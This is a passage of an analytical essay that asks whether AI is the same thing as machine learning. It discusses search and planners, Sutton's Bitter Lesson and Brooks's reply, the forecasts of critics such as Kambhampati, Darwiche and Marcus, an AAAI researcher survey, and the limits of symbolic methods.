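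The objection can also become circular, because under the AI effect people can dismiss every counterexample to the universal reading as ordinary software. Forbus writes that "There is more to AI than learning" and counts reasoning as a separate revolution on a par with deep learning. Amazon's engineers, for example, describe a new distributed system in a formal language, and a program called a *model checker* examines the possible orders of events. Some of the bugs it finds occur only after more than 30 events in a particular sequence, but the system runs so fast that they would probably turn up several times a week. Nobody trained the model checker on examples of bugs. Anyone defending the universal reading would need a reason to exclude such programs other than that they don't learn.

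Hybrid systems make the boundary harder to draw. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) is about planning, but it states that its goal is "to advance the field of Machine Learning". A leading machine learning conference offers authors this stock sentence, so it is weak evidence of how they see their work, but it shows how easily a planning paper can be counted as machine learning.

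If any product with a learned part counts as machine learning, the claim that most AI is machine learning is almost certainly true. But by the same rule, most AI is also search or hand-written rules, because the same products usually contain those. Counting parts separately avoids this problem, and AlphaZero's tree search is then a clear counterexample to the claim that all AI is machine learning.

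The claim that most AI is machine learning is still well supported for research, where about three-quarters of AI papers are labelled as machine learning, and for the products people call AI. It is less certain for software in general, because companies such as Amazon use solvers heavily, and any comparison depends on whether one counts programs, uses or money.

### Do people draw false conclusions?

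People who think all AI is machine learning might conclude that every AI system needs training data, that none can give guarantees, or that agents are a new idea. Few cases of this are documented, and most are mild.

The clearest problems with equating AI with machine learning concern training data. A lesson on AI misconceptions from Runestone Academy, which publishes online computing textbooks, teaches that AI's "outputs are only as good as the data it was trained on". That is false of a planner, which has no training data, although the advice would be sound if "data" included the domain model. *The Myths of AI*, from the operations research society INFORMS, tells businesses to get their data ready, build a model and watch for "model drift", which happens when real-world conditions no longer match the training data. Yet many INFORMS readers build optimisation models that need no training.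 The article may be using "AI" as shorthand for machine learning projects, in which case the advice is fine but the label is too broad.

The evidence about guarantees is indirect. Google's *Exploring 6 myths* includes the belief that all AI systems are "black boxes". Google presumably thought this belief common enough to answer, but the list doesn't show how many people hold it. An opaque system also doesn't necessarily lack guarantees, since Lean can check the proofs a neural network proposes even though the network may be a black box.

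The belief that agents are new is better documented. The EU's 2026 annex lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies, and AAAI says it is unclear how much recent work on agents draws on earlier work. But this mistake need not come from equating AI with machine learning, since an expert on planners could still be unaware of the agent programming language AgentSpeak.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group created PlanBench, described a more wasteful mistake in 2021. He had heard, though he admitted only anecdotally, that companies were turning their written procedures into training data so that a model could relearn the procedures. He also criticised researchers for training a program on billions of examples to solve Rubik's cube instead of accepting the puzzle's simple rules. That example is unfair, because the researchers did use the rules to generate scrambled cubes for practice. The program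 learned a heuristic from these cubes and then solved new ones with a version of A\*.

In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) want to correct what they call a "potential" misconception among the public and some policymakers that "AI is done, except for the scaling". They worry about its effect on public funding, because governments have often funded alternatives long before anyone knew which would succeed. They don't name a policymaker who holds this belief, which is a strong form of the replacement reading.

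None of these cases shows that equating AI with machine learning caused the mistake. A survey could test this by asking people what AI is, and then whether a program needs old timetables to learn from before it can write a new one. If people who equate the two fields got the second question wrong more often, the third premise would have much better support.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for something like the replacement reading in *The Bitter Lesson*. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes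 the program. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His first example is Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, in which he says learning played no big role. (The example is slightly awkward for him, since Deep Blue also relied on a lot of hand-built chess knowledge.) The essay therefore contradicts the view that learning replaces every other method. It supports the narrower claim that search and learning replace hand-written expertise such as MYCIN's rules. A SAT solver relies on search, so it is much closer to the methods he recommends than to the hand-written expertise he criticises.

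Planners are harder to classify, because their search is general but people write the domain model. In a delivery task, "the bridge is closed" is part of the problem, while "deliver the northern packages first" is advice about solving it. Most of Sutton's examples are about advice. More computation can't improve on a company's access policy as a statement of who may read a file, because the company decides that.

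However, learning can sometimes replace a domain model when that model describes how the world works. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, matched AlphaZero at chess without using the rules in its search. Instead, it learned a model of the game from play and used that model to search.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) argues that the contrast between search and learning is confusing, because a program can learn by searching through hypotheses until one fits the data, so it calls the alternative to search "approximation". It also points out that search tends to run one step at a time, which modern chips handle badly, so search is practical mainly for problems with a few abstract symbols. This is a better argument for the replacement reading than Sutton's own, although it would weaken if somebody found good ways to search in parallel.

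Rodney Brooks, who designed the subsumption architecture, replied within days with *A Better Lesson*. *A Better Lesson* argues that machine learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. People designed the image-recognition networks of the time to assume that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and they also chose the networks' structure, training method and labels. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He blames the lack of any built-in way to recognise a colour under different lighting, since people know that stop signs are red.

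Developments in image recognition since then mostly support Sutton. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which drops much of the built-in structure that Brooks considered essential. It did slightly worse than comparable older networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on 300 million. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps until there is enough data and computation to do without it.

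Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for most universities and that learning still needs a lot of human design. But Sutton objected only to writing down what people know about things like stop signs, not to designing a good learner. In 2025 Sutton criticised language models for learning mainly by imitating people instead of from their own experience, so even he doesn't think that every success of machine learning follows his lesson.

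### The critics' forecasts

Several well-known researchers have argued against equating AI with machine learning. They have been more accurate about what AI includes than in their predictions of what machine learning would fail to do.

In 2021, Kambhampati distinguished knowledge that people can state from knowledge that they can't. People can recognise a face without being able to explain how, so a program has to learn this from examples. But people can write down a company's procedures, and he argued that AI systems should use such explicit knowledge instead of learning everything from examples. He thought that purely learned systems were clearly far from being able to communicate in this way, but within a few years anybody could paste a manual into a chatbot and get sensible answers about it. His practical advice still applies, because giving a model the manual is far cheaper than training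 it on thousands of examples of people following it. His later claim that language models can't plan has held up poorly, but he was right that guaranteeing a plan is correct requires an outside checker.

In 2018, Adnan Darwiche of the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished *functions* fitted to data from *models* that a program can reason with. A list of left and right turns is a kind of function, but a driver who meets a roadblock needs a model, such as a map, to find another route. Darwiche also wrote that the tasks neural networks had mastered barely reached the level of many animals' abilities. That comparison is out of date, since AI models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

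Darwiche also wondered whether a learned function could ever play Go competitively without search. The closest answer comes from chess, where DeepMind researchers in 2024 trained a network that played fast games at grandmaster level without searching, though it had learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by search. Darwiche left the limits of functions open, and his main recommendation, to combine functions with models, looks sound after the AI proofs of 2026.

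Jordan predicted in the same year that, for the foreseeable future, computers wouldn't match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations. Learned models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes his forecast much weaker but doesn't quite refute it, because mathematics is tidier than the real world. His complaint about the label doesn't depend on the forecast.

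The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall and needed help from symbolic methods. If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and much stronger models followed. In 2025 Marcus argued that language models that run Python code vindicated his position, since they combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Many of the strongest systems do rely on such tools, which supports his argument, but language models also got much better at planning without them. Belle and Marcus describe neuro-symbolic AI as a "broad church". If the term covers every chatbot that can use a calculator, it is hard to see what result could count against the approach.

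The agent researcher Michael Wooldridge argued in 2022 that large learned models were limited because they have no body and don't act in the physical world. He expected them to be useful but not the final step in AI's development. His view has held up best of the five, partly because it was the most cautious. The most striking advances since then have been in text, code and mathematics. Still, AAAI describes good work on using language models to write plans for robots, so the lack of a body may be less of an obstacle than he thought.

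Jensen and colleagues argue more generally against the replacement reading. They note that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each looked like the future of AI until newer approaches superseded them, and that today's neural networks may be superseded too. However, three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and one of the limitations they cite, planning, has shrunk a great deal since they wrote. "Superseded" is also too strong for methods that banks, chip designers and hospitals still use.

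In some areas, machine learning is replacing the people who write symbolic programs faster than it is replacing the programs. Language models now write SAT solvers, heuristics and domain models, and general search algorithms still run them. This counts against the view that machine learning is replacing symbolic AI, but it also counts against the hope that symbolic methods would keep human experts at the centre of AI.

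### What researchers thought in 2025

A survey in AAAI's report can be cited against the view that machine learning has replaced other AI techniques. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% put it at half or more, including 24.8% at three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less.

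AAAI wanted the views of its whole community and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning, so the 61.8% represents roughly 160 people, or about a third of all respondents.

These respondents chose to take the survey and then chose this topic, so it is unsurprising that 79% of them called reasoning relevant to their own research. AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied systems includes a warning about the same bias in its own results. A survey of people at NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference, might well have produced a different result.

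It is also unclear what the percentage in the question is a percentage of. In a system where a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them, for example, almost all of the system is learned if measured by size, but the guarantee that a proof is correct comes entirely from Lean, the symbolic part. Two respondents who agree about how such a system works could therefore give answers of 5% and 75%.

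The respondents still valued learning, and about 77% rated its integration with reasoning as very important. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before language models caught up with planners and before the AI proofs of 2026. Those proofs could have moved opinion in either direction, since a learned model found them and a symbolic program checked them. The survey is modest evidence that many AI researchers rejected the replacement reading at the time, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

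### Overstating symbolic methods

People who reject the equation can make the opposite mistake. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The theorem prover EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Both programs were mainly symbolic, so the methods did achieve what Simon and Newell predicted, but about three decades late. Darwiche, who defends reasoning with models, considers some views promoted in the expert systems era scientifically absurd.

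Forbus compares people with AI reasoning systems and rates the systems "very high" for depth, the number of steps they can chain together, and people "medium". But he rates the systems narrow in knowledge and low in flexibility, whereas people have wide knowledge and high flexibility. The most impressive systems start work only after somebody has turned a messy situation into a formal problem, which is a large part of what professionals do. For example, a solver can schedule an airline's crews better than any person, but it can't find out that the pilots are about to strike.

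Defenders of symbolic AI also tend to exaggerate how easy it is to understand. People can read a rule, but they can't always follow what a million rules imply. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue leaves three numbers of the same colour that satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. A program can check every step of the proof, but it takes up about 200 terabytes, so no person could read it, and it offers little insight into why such a triple first becomes unavoidable at 7,825.

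For some tasks, nobody can write the rules. Researchers spent decades trying to describe by hand what distinguishes one face or spoken word from another, and learned models now recognise both far better than systems built on those descriptions. Although Kambhampati criticises learning from examples, he calls it fruitless to insist on explicit knowledge for recognising faces.
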